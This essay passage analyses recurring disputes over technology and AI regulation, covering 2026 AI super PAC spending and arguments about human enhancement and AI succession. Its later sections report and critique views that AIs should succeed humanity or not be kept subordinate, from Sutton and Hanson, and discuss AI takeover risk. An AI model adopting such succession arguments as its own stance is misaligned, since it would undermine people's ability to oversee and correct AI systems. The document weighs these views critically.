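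Both sides can make a reasonable case at every stage. While a technology is new, cautious people can say that nobody knows what it will do, and enthusiasts can say that nobody has shown any harm. Both are right because there is little evidence yet about its effects. Once the technology has spread, its defenders can say that too much depends on it to restrict it now, and its critics can answer that they warned this would happen.

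Social media went through the whole sequence. When Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in 2006, few people wanted to keep teenagers off it, and there was little evidence for or against doing so. In December 2025 Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms, which most Australian teenagers were already using. The government could evidently still impose controls this late, but it had to take away something many children relied on to talk to their friends.

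People can sometimes escape the dilemma, as biologists did by testing recombinant bacteria in secure laboratories before the technology spread. The industry paid for most of the research on leaded petrol, so ignorance that seems unavoidable may partly depend on who has a reason to investigate.

Collingridge's advice was to prefer technologies that people can correct easily, and to introduce them in steps small enough to learn from. AI systems differ a good deal in how easily they can be corrected. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it, even if customers complain. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy, so nobody can recall them all. In the American elections of 2026, voters were much angrier about data centres than about published weights, which suggests that irreversibility is not the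 main cause of disputes about AI.

### Hirschman's ready-made arguments

The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to political reform in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found that opponents of the French Revolution, of votes for all and of the welfare state relied on the same three arguments. The perversity thesis is that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility thesis is that it will make no difference. The jeopardy thesis is that it will endanger a valuable earlier achievement.

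Hirschman then found three equally convenient arguments among reformers. They assumed that all good reforms support one another, that only immediate action could prevent disaster, or that history was on their side.

None of Hirschman's cases was a dispute about a machine. If his list also fits AI, people may be drawing on a stock of arguments they would use against almost any change. But AI and its regulation are both changes, and a person who is progressive about the technology is often conservative about regulating it. The "reactionary" arguments in the table all come from people who wanted AI development to continue.

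*The Dual Imperative* (Carvão, 2024) is an example of the reformers' arguments. It proposes a framework that combines innovation with regulation, and rejects the idea that a country has to choose between them.

| Argument | What it claims | An example about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perversity | The reform will make the problem worse | Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, on the proposed six-month pause (2023): "it will simply benefit China" |
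| Futility | The reform will change nothing | Sam Altman, in an email to Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop AI (2015): "If it's going to happen anyway" |
| Jeopardy | The reform will endanger an earlier achievement | J. D. Vance, on excessive regulation (2025): it "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" |
| Synergy | Good aims support each other | Carvão, on innovation and regulation (2024): "a False Choice" |
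| Imminent danger | Only immediate action can prevent disaster | Eliezer Yudkowsky, on building superintelligence (2023): "If we go ahead on this everyone will die" |
| History is on our side | The change is coming, so people should welcome it | Altman (2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." |

Some of these quotations fit more than one row. For example, the claim that regulation will give China the lead is a perversity argument if the regulation is meant to improve safety, because the most advanced AI would then belong to companies the speaker trusts less. It is a jeopardy argument if the speaker values America's lead for its own sake.

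Schmidt's claim fits a row of the table, but whether it is true depends on how far behind Chinese companies are, whether they would keep going during an American pause, and how much they learn from American models. Suppose they are eight months behind. If they carried on at full speed, a six-month pause would cut America's lead to two months. If half of their progress came from imitating American models, they would slow to half speed, and the lead would fall only to five months. A year-long pause would erase the lead in the first case and leave two months in the second. These numbers are invented, but people can look for the real ones.

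Perversity arguments and warnings of imminent danger are both sometimes correct. The cost of removing arsenic from water reportedly drove some people to worse wells, and the warnings about the ozone layer were right. Hirschman thought that a sensible person examines the risks of both action and inaction.

Believing that AI will be built anyway can make it true. Altman went on to write that it would be good for someone other than Google to build AI first, and OpenAI was founded that December. Suppose five companies would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence. If each is sure that the other four will continue, all five will continue, and each will have been right about the others. But this would not be evidence that an agreement among them, with some way of checking compliance, was bound to fail.

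People who oppose a pause on AI development often say both that it would be futile, because somebody will build AI anyway, and that it would help China. Both claims can be true if a pause would change who builds AI but not whether it gets built. But anyone who argues this has accepted that policy can affect who builds AI, so it is fair to ask why it couldn't also affect how carefully they build it.

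Carvão's argument also needs checking case by case, because whether regulation conflicts with innovation depends on the regulation. A required safety test might increase a product's sales by making customers trust it, whereas a licence that takes two years to obtain would probably delay the product's release.

People can arrive at similar arguments independently, just as two chess players who have never met may find the same reply to an opening because it is a good move. Tyler Cowen's objection to the 2023 pause resembled Ray Kurzweil's reply to Bill Joy. Cowen may have been repeating a familiar argument, or he may have faced much the same situation as Kurzweil and reasoned well about it. People using an argument or a word where it plainly doesn't fit would be better evidence of copying than similarity alone.

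### Who gains and who loses

Calestous Juma, a Kenyan scholar of technology policy who taught at Harvard, studied opposition to new products from coffee to genetically engineered salmon in *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016). He concluded that people oppose a technology mainly because they could lose income, status or a way of life, and rarely just because it is new. They object most when they expect a few people to take the benefits while everyone shares the risks.

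Margarine is one example. A French chemist patented it in 1869 as a cheap substitute for butter, and American dairy farmers soon saw it as a threat to their living. In 1886 they persuaded Congress to tax it and to require licences for making and selling it. Several states made shops dye it pink so that nobody would want it. The farmers' allies talked about health, fraud and the decline of the family farm, but they had an obvious interest in the price of butter. Congress didn't repeal the federal taxes until 1950.

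Recorded music is a better test of Juma's explanation, because the losers eventually got paid. In August 1942 the American Federation of Musicians ordered its members to stop making records, which radio stations and bars were playing instead of hiring bands. The last big record companies gave in after more than two years and agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a fund that hired musicians for free public concerts. The musicians then went back to the studios, even though records threatened live bands as much as before, which is good evidence that the dispute was mainly about money.

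This explanation works less well for people with no apparent financial interest in opposing a technology. Jacob Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic to warn about AI, and Leon Kass, who opposed cloning, had no business that it threatened. Anyone who suspects a hidden motive in such cases needs to identify it.

### Campaign money in 2026

The older industry had the best-organised funding in the margarine dispute, whereas people who build AI or invest in it have supplied much of the money on both sides of the AI dispute. They give mostly through super PACs, American campaign committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates.

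Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) lists its main donors from federal filings. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. Molly White's running count, *Leading the Future* (Citation Needed), shows that the network had raised $80.8 million, so these four people supplied about 93% of the total. The network had spent $37.6 million on 50 races.

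Leading the Future's own fundraising figure is much larger. It announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Its federal filing for the first quarter, Leading the Future (2026), records $25 million in receipts. Some of the announced money may have been pledges that donors never paid. Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI. The network is also affiliated with a non-profit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

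The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and is backed by Anthropic, which gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the money on elections, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the network. The condition restricts less than it seems to if Anthropic's money pays for other work and frees other donors' money for campaigns.

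AI safety campaigners and their industry opponents now spend roughly comparable amounts. Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million by mid-October, more than Leading the Future's $37.6 million, though the two figures come from different counts and support only a rough comparison. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, uses another count and finds that "Big AI" gave over $180 million to political groups. It includes Anthropic in "Big AI" alongside OpenAI and Andreessen, so by its count much of the contest is between members of the same industry.

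The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state law on AI safety and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in June's Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether those voters wanted AI to move faster.

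The Leading the Future and Public First networks care more about a candidate's position on AI than about party. In one Florida district, Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $259,574 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won, while Public First's Republican arm spent $857,426 on his opponent.

By November, candidates could use industry money against their opponents. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. Sledge had found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. In October, Altman had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

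The ballot measures fit Juma's explanation well. A town with a new data centre gets the building and the strain on its power grid, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Graham's defeat is weaker evidence, since Democrats did well in many places that night. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write for the Center for AI Safety, which favours regulation, but even they concede in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results. In a poll they cite, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more named corruption or the cost of living.

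Spending by one side also seems to have prompted donations to the other. Public First began a few months after Leading the Future, to counter it. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he started donating after he saw how much Leading the Future was raising. He had watched the cryptocurrency industry spend heavily in 2024 to influence what candidates would say about it, and he feared that politicians would be too frightened to speak about AI.

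### "Luddite", "doomer" and other labels

People have used "Luddite" as an insult for so long that they apply it to almost anyone. ITIF, the pro-technology think tank, used to give an annual Luddite Award for resistance to innovation. In January 2016 it gave the award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, including Elon Musk. Musk had co-founded OpenAI a month earlier, so even if his warnings were wrong, he was not trying to stop AI development.

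Some critics of technology companies now accept the name "Luddite". The journalist Brian Merchant, in *Blood in the Machine* (2023), defends the Luddites as workers who objected to how factory owners used machines, and he compares them to people whose jobs technology companies threaten today. This use of the name is closer to the history, but it fits only some critics of AI, because those who fear human extinction would fear it just as much if every worker were financially secure.

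"Doomer" is more recent. In the 2000s it often meant someone who expected the world to run short of oil and civilisation to collapse, and some people called themselves doomers. In the AI debate the word is mostly hostile, and it covers both Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster and Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, which could still leave survival far more likely than not. Few people would call a surgeon a doomer for telling a patient that an operation carried a 10% risk of death.

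The political networks also choose their words carefully. A spokesman for Leading the Future told Axios that it was building "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", which implies that its opponents are against innovation. Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although Anthropic, one of Public First's main backers, is part of that industry. Guardrails Alliance (2026), a safety group that technology workers support, writes that Leading the Future's money came almost entirely from "a handful of Silicon Valley billionaires". Federal filings largely support this description, though Guardrails Alliance's total of $125.5 million is well above the receipts in Citation Needed's count.

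Senior Trump administration officials turned on the effective altruism movement in mid-September (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Critics replied that this was a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The president's allies also tried to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*).

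Tyler Johnston, the campaigner who accused industry insiders of promoting the backlash against AI safety, tried to measure the backlash. He used keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 Twitter posts and identified dozens of accounts attacking safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common after Coxon's resignation. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, Leading the Future and Andreessen's investment firm.

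Johnston makes a good case that people with a stake in AI joined the backlash, but a much weaker one that they organised it. The reports by Scribner and by Curi and Caputo support part of his account, since both found people close to the president making these attacks, but they don't show that AI companies directed them. Johnston searched for attacks and then counted who had made them, so his method can't show how typical these accounts were of all critics, or whether safety advocates were posting in a similar pattern. We would also expect a sudden rise without any plan, because Coxon's post had 173 million views and gave everyone the same subject at once. Payments, shared instructions or identical wording from supposedly independent accounts would be stronger evidence of coordination. Johnston acknowledges that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry, and that safety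 groups are well funded too.

### How far each explanation goes

Collingridge's dilemma best explains why disputes keep returning. Nobody fully knows the effects of a technology when it is new, and many people depend on it once it has spread, regardless of who owns it or what arguments they have heard. The dilemma makes a dispute possible, but somebody usually has to foresee a loss before one starts. Smartphones spread for most of a decade before many people campaigned against them, although nobody knew how they would affect children.

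Reused arguments help less to explain why disputes return, because people facing the same dilemma could work out most of Hirschman's arguments for themselves. They would be very unlikely to come up with the same labels independently. Nobody describing Musk from scratch in 2016 would have compared him to the Nottinghamshire knitters known as Luddites. "Doomer", once used for people who expected oil to run out, is no better suited to someone who thinks AI will probably not kill us. We would expect this poor fit if people had borrowed the words from earlier disputes. Money then helps determine which labels the public hears most often.

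The intensity of a dispute depends mostly on who gains and who loses. The dairy industry kept federal taxes on margarine in place for 64 years, though margarine posed little danger to society. The musicians stopped fighting when they got their fund. In 2026, AI companies and their investors spent heavily on rules that could affect their profits, and towns voted against data centres that would mostly benefit other people.

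People who fear extinction are the main exception. If Yudkowsky is right, AI will kill the investors too, so his dispute with them isn't about how to share the gains. A government could partly test Juma's explanation by giving every citizen a share of AI companies' profits and people who live near data centres cheap electricity. If he was right, much of the opposition from truck drivers and local residents would fade. Yudkowsky would presumably still want AI development to stop, because no payment could compensate people for being killed.

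## Do the arguments about enhancement carry over to AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to ban superintelligence, but he also wants scientists to make people more intelligent. This makes him one of the most conservative people in the AI debate and one of the most progressive about human enhancement. These positions can be consistent because AI and human enhancement differ in ways that affect which of the transhumanists' and bioconservatives' arguments work in each case.

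### Four differences

| | Human enhancement | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it change? | The person who takes the treatment, or a child whose parents chose it | Nobody's body, but nearly everybody's circumstances |
| Who consents? | Adults for themselves, and parents for their children | Developers and their customers, but few of the other people it affects |
| Can people stop halfway? | Usually, because each generation takes decades to grow up | Perhaps, but competition makes it hard |
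| Does anyone recognisably human continue? | Yes, unless the changes are extreme | That depends on what the machines do |

Habermas objected to editing an embryo's genes on behalf of the person it changes, such as Clara, the child designed to be musical. Training an AI model involves no such child, and it changes nobody's body. Sandel's objection to the wish for mastery carries over more easily, because people can also express that wish by building a machine.

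Part of Fukuyama's argument also carries over. AI wouldn't alter human nature, but much abler beings might still claim rights over the people they had surpassed. In his reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom made an exception for a machine powerful enough to take over the planet. That exception, which hardly mattered to the argument about enhancement, is central to the one about AI.

The transhumanists' appeal to liberty largely fails for superintelligence, because a company that builds it exposes everyone to whatever risk there is, while a woman who takes a memory drug risks her own brain. A libertarian could therefore defend the drug and oppose superintelligence on the same principle. The appeal to liberty was already hard to apply to enhancing children, who couldn't consent, and AI puts nearly everyone in their position. Developers can fairly reply that nobody asked the handloom weavers to agree to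 the power loom, and that there would be no new technology if everyone had a veto. But this reply is much stronger for a technology that might put people out of work than for one that might kill them.

People can stop partway with enhancement. A country can let parents screen embryos for disease but forbid them to edit genes, and keep that rule for decades. Anyone who wanted to see how a designed child turned out before designing another would have to wait about twenty years. O'Hara's advice to take small, reversible steps and evaluate each one suits enhancement well. AI companies can follow it too, by testing each model before they train a stronger one, but a company that pauses to test may fall behind one that doesn't. An AI that could do AI research might also develop a stronger model itself.

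Cohen's critics defended enhancement by distinguishing between improving a thing and replacing it. A woman with a better memory is still the same woman, and even a heavily edited child would have parents and a childhood. The critics could not use that defence if machines replaced people altogether, and Cohen's case for keeping valuable things would then apply to humanity itself. A computer emulation of a particular person's brain falls somewhere between improvement and replacement.

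A person can therefore take different sides on enhancement and AI without contradicting herself. Some people take the opposite positions from Yudkowsky, favoring AI but not enhancement. The answers to Pew's 2021 survey imply that at least a third of Americans welcomed facial recognition by police but not brain chips, though facial recognition is very different from superintelligence.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

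In *Sites*, an email he wrote at seventeen, Yudkowsky (1996) announced two new web pages. One proposed "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" as an "Interim Meaning of Life". By the singularity he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. The other page was a guide to enhancing human intelligence with the technology of the day.

He later described his upbringing in *Raised in Technophilia*, on the site Read the Sequences. As a boy he divided the world into Good Guys, the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards, and Bad Guys, who had opposed smallpox vaccination and anaesthetics in childbirth. He was suspicious of anyone who said technology has risks as well as benefits, because they seemed to want either applause or a ban.

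Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998 and were about nanotechnology, the idea of building machines molecule by molecule. Other enthusiasts said that people could easily defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons, for instance behind walls of diamond. Yudkowsky pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear bomb, and realised that intelligent life on Earth might not survive. He kept his plan but changed the reason for it, which was now that AI had to arrive before the weapons did.

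In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky aimed for a self-improving AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. He chose AI over enhanced humans because he thought it would be easier to develop. He wrote that his supporters should be ready to oppose any regulation of AI, or to evade it if it passed, and that the project could move to Australia or even China if American laws became too inconvenient.

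In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and realising what it would have done. By then he no longer expected a clever machine to be kind. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) reports that he now argues that "only law can prevent extinction". He said so after someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in April 2026, an attack he condemned.

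Yudkowsky mainly changed a factual belief about machines and did not become conservative about technology in general. In *Raised in Technophilia* he still thought that American drug regulators did more harm than good, citing an estimate that their slow approvals prevented 5,000 casualties a year and caused at least 20,000.

His history makes it hard to dismiss him as someone who simply fears new things, but it is also a reason to be cautious about his forecasts. In 1999 he thought humanity probably had to build superintelligence by about 2010 to avoid being destroyed by nanotechnology. 2010 passed without superintelligence or destruction by nanotechnology, so critics can reasonably ask for better evidence for his current forecasts.

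### Making people clever enough to control AI

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. On the book's website, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* invites biotechnology researchers, investors and policymakers to help make people more intelligent. Alignment means giving an AI goals that are safe for it to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is probably possible in principle but far too hard for today's researchers, who would have to succeed on the first critical attempt.

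They don't expect AI to solve the problem for us. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page on the site, explains that an AI able to solve it would also be clever enough to be dangerous, and that nobody could check whether its solution was safe. More time would not be enough either. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community* quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers given a hundred years would choose "a plausible-sounding non-solution" that kills everyone.

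Enhanced humans, by contrast, would be "pre-aligned", because people share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. This argument relies on the shared human nature that Fukuyama wanted to protect, so it works only if enhancement leaves that nature intact. Enhancement seems likely to do so if the gain in intelligence is modest, but this is less certain if the gain is enormous. Even with human nature unchanged, very intelligent people with an ordinary desire for status could do a great deal of harm.

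In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, the blogger tsvibt (2025) supports the plan with Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. tsvibt argues that making people less intelligent would not reduce existential risk and that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, so greater intelligence would probably reduce the risk.

The first premise is doubtful for the risk from AI, because people who weren't clever enough to design computer chips could never build superintelligence. Extra intelligence speeds up the dangerous work as well as the safety work. Suppose that people need 20 years to build superintelligence and 30 to learn to control it. If enhancement doubled the speed of both, they would need 10 years and 15, and superintelligence would still come first. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety work much more than the dangerous work, or if a ban delays the building of superintelligence.

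The ban would have to last a long time. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* points out that an enhanced child born today would not start doing research for 20 to 25 years. Screening embryos with present methods would also bring only a small gain. Supporters can answer, as a participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* argues, that a pause would be wasted if nobody had prepared to use it.

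Habermas's objection would apply especially strongly to these children. Clara's parents only wanted her to be musical. A girl whose parents chose her genes so that she could save humanity from AI would grow up under a much heavier expectation, and might find it harder than Clara to decide to do something else.

### Do both camps want the same future?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks cautious transhumanists and accelerationists hold closely related views, despite their quarrel. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a map of ideologies five feet across. Accelerationists would be about an inch from longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future, and both would be about three feet from researchers who study the harm AI does now.

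Torres accepts that the two groups disagree about the danger of AI and about regulation. The accelerationist Guillaume Verdon also wants to maximise the use of energy, while longtermists want to maximise value, such as happiness. But both groups hope that intelligence will spread through space and that technology will remake or replace the human body. The longtermist William MacAskill writes that if future people are sufficiently well off, a civilisation twice as large is "twice as good". Bostrom has suggested that permanently preventing people from transforming human nature could itself be an existential catastrophe.

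Torres and Timnit Gebru named this family "TESCREAL" in 2023, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres was once a transhumanist and now calls the movement a secular religion. In the interview with Religion News Service, Torres says that our species would be "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated" even in the movement's best outcome.

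Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, replied in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* and again in the same Religion News Service article. Brennan thinks it is misleading to group Marc Andreessen with people like Yudkowsky. Andreessen expects AI to transform the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to make people immortal. Brennan also calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have met, and objects to Torres treating a transhumanist who hopes to live for ever as someone who favours extinction.

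Brennan admits that rationalists dislike Andreessen partly because their views are so similar: "The thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran." Torres is right about the hopes that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Verdon share, and someone like Kass, who objects to those hopes, has reason to oppose all three. But two surgeons can want the same recovery for a patient and disagree about whether an operation will kill him, and the patient would care more about that disagreement than about their shared goal.

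Torres's account also covers only part of the cautious side. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and a person can fear being killed by it without hoping for digital immortality.

### Hanson on our descendants

Torres and Brennan differ partly over whether a radically changed successor would still be one of us. The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, takes an unusually broad view of who counts. He regrets society's restraint on genetic engineering as well as its fear of AI, so he is progressive in both cases. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reasons roughly as follows:

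1. Human culture is very flexible. Over the past 100,000 years it has changed greatly, at about the same rate as technology and the economy.
2. That rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
3. Even without AI, our descendants will therefore soon have values very different from ours. They will be more powerful than we are, and some of us may live to meet them.
4. The most feared kind of AI takeover differs from this mainly in three ways. The newcomers are machines, the change comes faster, and a single machine is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of older minds.
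5. These differences don't justify fearing AI so much more than we fear our own descendants.

At fifty times the present rate of change, someone who lived another forty years would see two thousand years' worth. Hanson suspects that if people had understood what was coming, they would have voted against most of the changes we now call progress. He thinks that fifty years ago the public got an unusually vivid look at a nuclear-powered future and rejected it.

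Hanson also argues that AIs are "literally our descendants" rather than strangers. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette, he defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants. He argues that most of our genes in this sense have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years, and that people are now passing on laughter, friendship, law and much else to AI. He compares people who want to stop AIs to someone who would keep everyone on Earth for fear that space settlers might one day attack it.

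That definition assumes part of what he needs to prove. AIs are our descendants in his sense only if they carry on the values that guide our behaviour, and he and Yudkowsky disagree about whether they will. A system trained on millions of love letters can write a good one, but may not care about anybody. If it does care, it makes sense to think of it as a kind of child, but calling an uncaring system a descendant won't make it treat us any better. Space settlers are an easier case, because they would start out as human beings.

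We can also learn little about other kinds of mind from the history of human values. Every culture that anthropologists have studied consisted of people with much the same brain, and each baby starts with that brain whatever its parents believe. In Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, a speaker called Katja suggests that people keep core values, such as experiencing happiness, while an AI could have any values. Hanson replies that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do.

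Hanson may be right about the ancients, but even the widest survey of human cultures covers only one species, so it can't show that machines will stay within the human range. They may still do so, because companies train AI on human writing, which makes it unlikely to resemble a mind picked at random from all possible minds.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that training a mind reveals little about what it will want later. For example, natural selection gave people a taste for energy-rich food, and people later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides almost no energy. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that this argument is too broad, because it would also count against any descendants changed by selection or training. In a comment on his post, Falk Lieder adds that the taste for sucralose was predictable because a rough detector of sugar will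 respond to anything similar, so engineers might be able to anticipate such faults in AI.

Both replies count against the claim that we can learn nothing from training. But Hanson's comparison leaves out that human generations have the same kind of brain, which limits how far their values can drift. A machine's goals may have no such limit.

AIs may also have less reason to protect humans than powerful people have to protect weaker ones. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), also in Quillette, Hanson observes that working adults could try to kill all retired people and take their property. He thinks laws prevent this, as does the fear that one such seizure would lead to others. But workers also have a reason to protect the old because they expect to be old themselves one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. Hanson could answer that an AI might expect newer AIs to overtake it,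 and so want a rule that protects the obsolete. That is a reasonable hope if there are many AIs of similar power, but not if one gets so far ahead that it doesn't expect to be overtaken.

### Carlsmith on otherness and control

Hanson accuses people who fear AI of "othering" it, as people have long done to foreigners. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the charge seriously in a series of essays on otherness and control. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he replies that some differences deserve fear. If Bob likes murder, for example, it is reasonable to keep power away from him. Yudkowsky and others like him would also generally care about the welfare of a machine that could feel, so their objection is not to silicon as such.

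Hanson expects companies to train AIs to fit into human jobs, and infers that AIs will share human values. Carlsmith thinks this inference is too quick. Hanson also takes for granted that laws would still protect people once AIs held most of the power.

Carlsmith points out that even if Hanson is right that our human descendants will have values we would find horrifying even after careful thought, this would be a reason to worry about them as well, not to stop worrying about AI.

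Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix our values for us. We are, but Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because almost any being, even one that wanted to maximise suffering, would be glad that its makers didn't make something else. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, he would have been wrong by his own standards to stop later generations from abolishing it. Hanson can't easily use this defence of letting values change, because he denies that reasoning did much to change people's values.

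Carlsmith's *On the abolition of man* applies to AI a worry that the writer C. S. Lewis raised in 1943, that people able to shape later generations would hold a terrible power over them. Habermas's objection can be made here too, with engineers in the place of Clara's parents and the AI in the place of Clara. Carlsmith answers that our own values include tolerance and respect for values unlike ours, so we needn't want copies of ourselves. Engineers also can't leave the matter to nature, as Clara's parents could have, because any way of training a model will shape what it values. Carlsmith is still uneasy about people who want to control the values of everyone who comes after them.

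### Sutton's welcome

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, thinks people should welcome their successors. He gave his reasons to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He argues that no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable".

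Sutton's first premise, that people have no common view of how to run the world, is true, but it doesn't establish that they can't stop. Governments had no such common view when they agreed to phase out the gases that destroy ozone, because they needed to agree only about the gases. Sutton's argument also leaves open whether the successors will be machines or enhanced humans, which matters because people who dread succession by machines might accept enhanced humans.

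Even if AI is inevitable, it may not be welcome, so Sutton needs a separate argument for celebrating it. He sees AI as a great stage in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars and planets and the beginning of life. He says living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people will understand the intelligence they design. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes another talk, in which he warned against keeping AIs in an inferior position.

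Patel agrees that succession is likely but asks what kind it will be. He points out that the Nazis were human, but nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. He also doubts that people fully understand the entities they are creating. He suggests treating AI as good parents treat children, instilling honesty and integrity in it without planning its whole life.

Sutton doubts that there are values everyone can agree on, and thinks people should not feel entitled to control the future just because they were here first. He is open to change partly because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". But he also says that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that handing power to machines is inevitable. If most people would refuse to hand over power, and companies build those machines anyway, the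 change is not voluntary. An adult who chooses to augment herself meets Sutton's condition much more easily.

### Leo XIV on human limits

Hanson and Sutton are progressive about both enhancement and AI, and Pope Leo XIV is wary of both. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter of Catholic teaching), Leo XIV (2026) discusses enhancement and AI together in a chapter on technology and "dominance". He describes AI as "a valuable tool that requires vigilance", and discusses responsibility, transparency and how to govern it.

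Leo discusses transhumanism and posthumanism under the heading "What must not be lost", and calls them "underlying narratives". He contrasts them with "the limit, the heart, the grandeur of the human person". This places human limits beside human greatness, where a transhumanist would treat those limits as obstacles to it. Leo keeps the hope of becoming "more than human", but finds its authentic form in grace, which Catholics understand as God's free and unearned help. The chapter ends with "two cities and two loves", an allusion to Augustine, who contrasted a city founded on love of self with one founded on love of God.

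Leo's argument resembles Sandel's view that talents are gifts, but Leo believes that God gives them. The argument applies both to altering embryos and to training machines because it concerns what people hope technology will do for them. Better engineering would not resolve the objection, which would still apply if enhancement were safe and AI were perfectly obedient.

Vaccines are as much a problem for Leo's argument as for Sandel's, because anyone who values limits has to explain which ones to keep. People who don't believe in God have little reason to accept that grace is the right way to exceed those limits, though they may share Leo's suspicion of dominance.

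Supporters of Leo's view and of Yudkowsky's could campaign together to halt superintelligence. If they succeeded, they would soon disagree about how to use the time gained, because Yudkowsky's supporters would want to start enhancing people.

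## Which choices does a line from fast to slow leave out?

Two people who both want AI to slow down may disagree about which research should continue, who should control it and how to use the extra time. A line from fast to slow leaves out those disagreements. It also leaves out the choice of which technologies to develop first, because it represents technology as a single thing that arrives sooner or later.

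### "Technology" as a single bucket

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, says that treating technology as a single category is a "bucket error", a term for lumping different ideas together in one mental bucket. In the original example, a girl who wants to be a writer misspells a word and insists that she spelled it correctly, because she has put "being a writer" and "spelling well" in the same bucket. The "technology" bucket holds ploughs, hair clips, glucose monitors that keep diabetics alive, and computer viruses written to do harm. Even if these technologies have been good for humanity on the whole, that is weak evidence about the next one. AI could also be classed as a weapon or an alien mind, and each of these categories would lead to a different forecast.

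It is still reasonable to start from the rule that technology is usually good, just as we start from the rule that lying is wrong, but evidence about a particular case can override either rule. The rule about technology also doesn't settle what to do about a small chance of disaster, since someone who thinks AI will probably be good can still find a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high.

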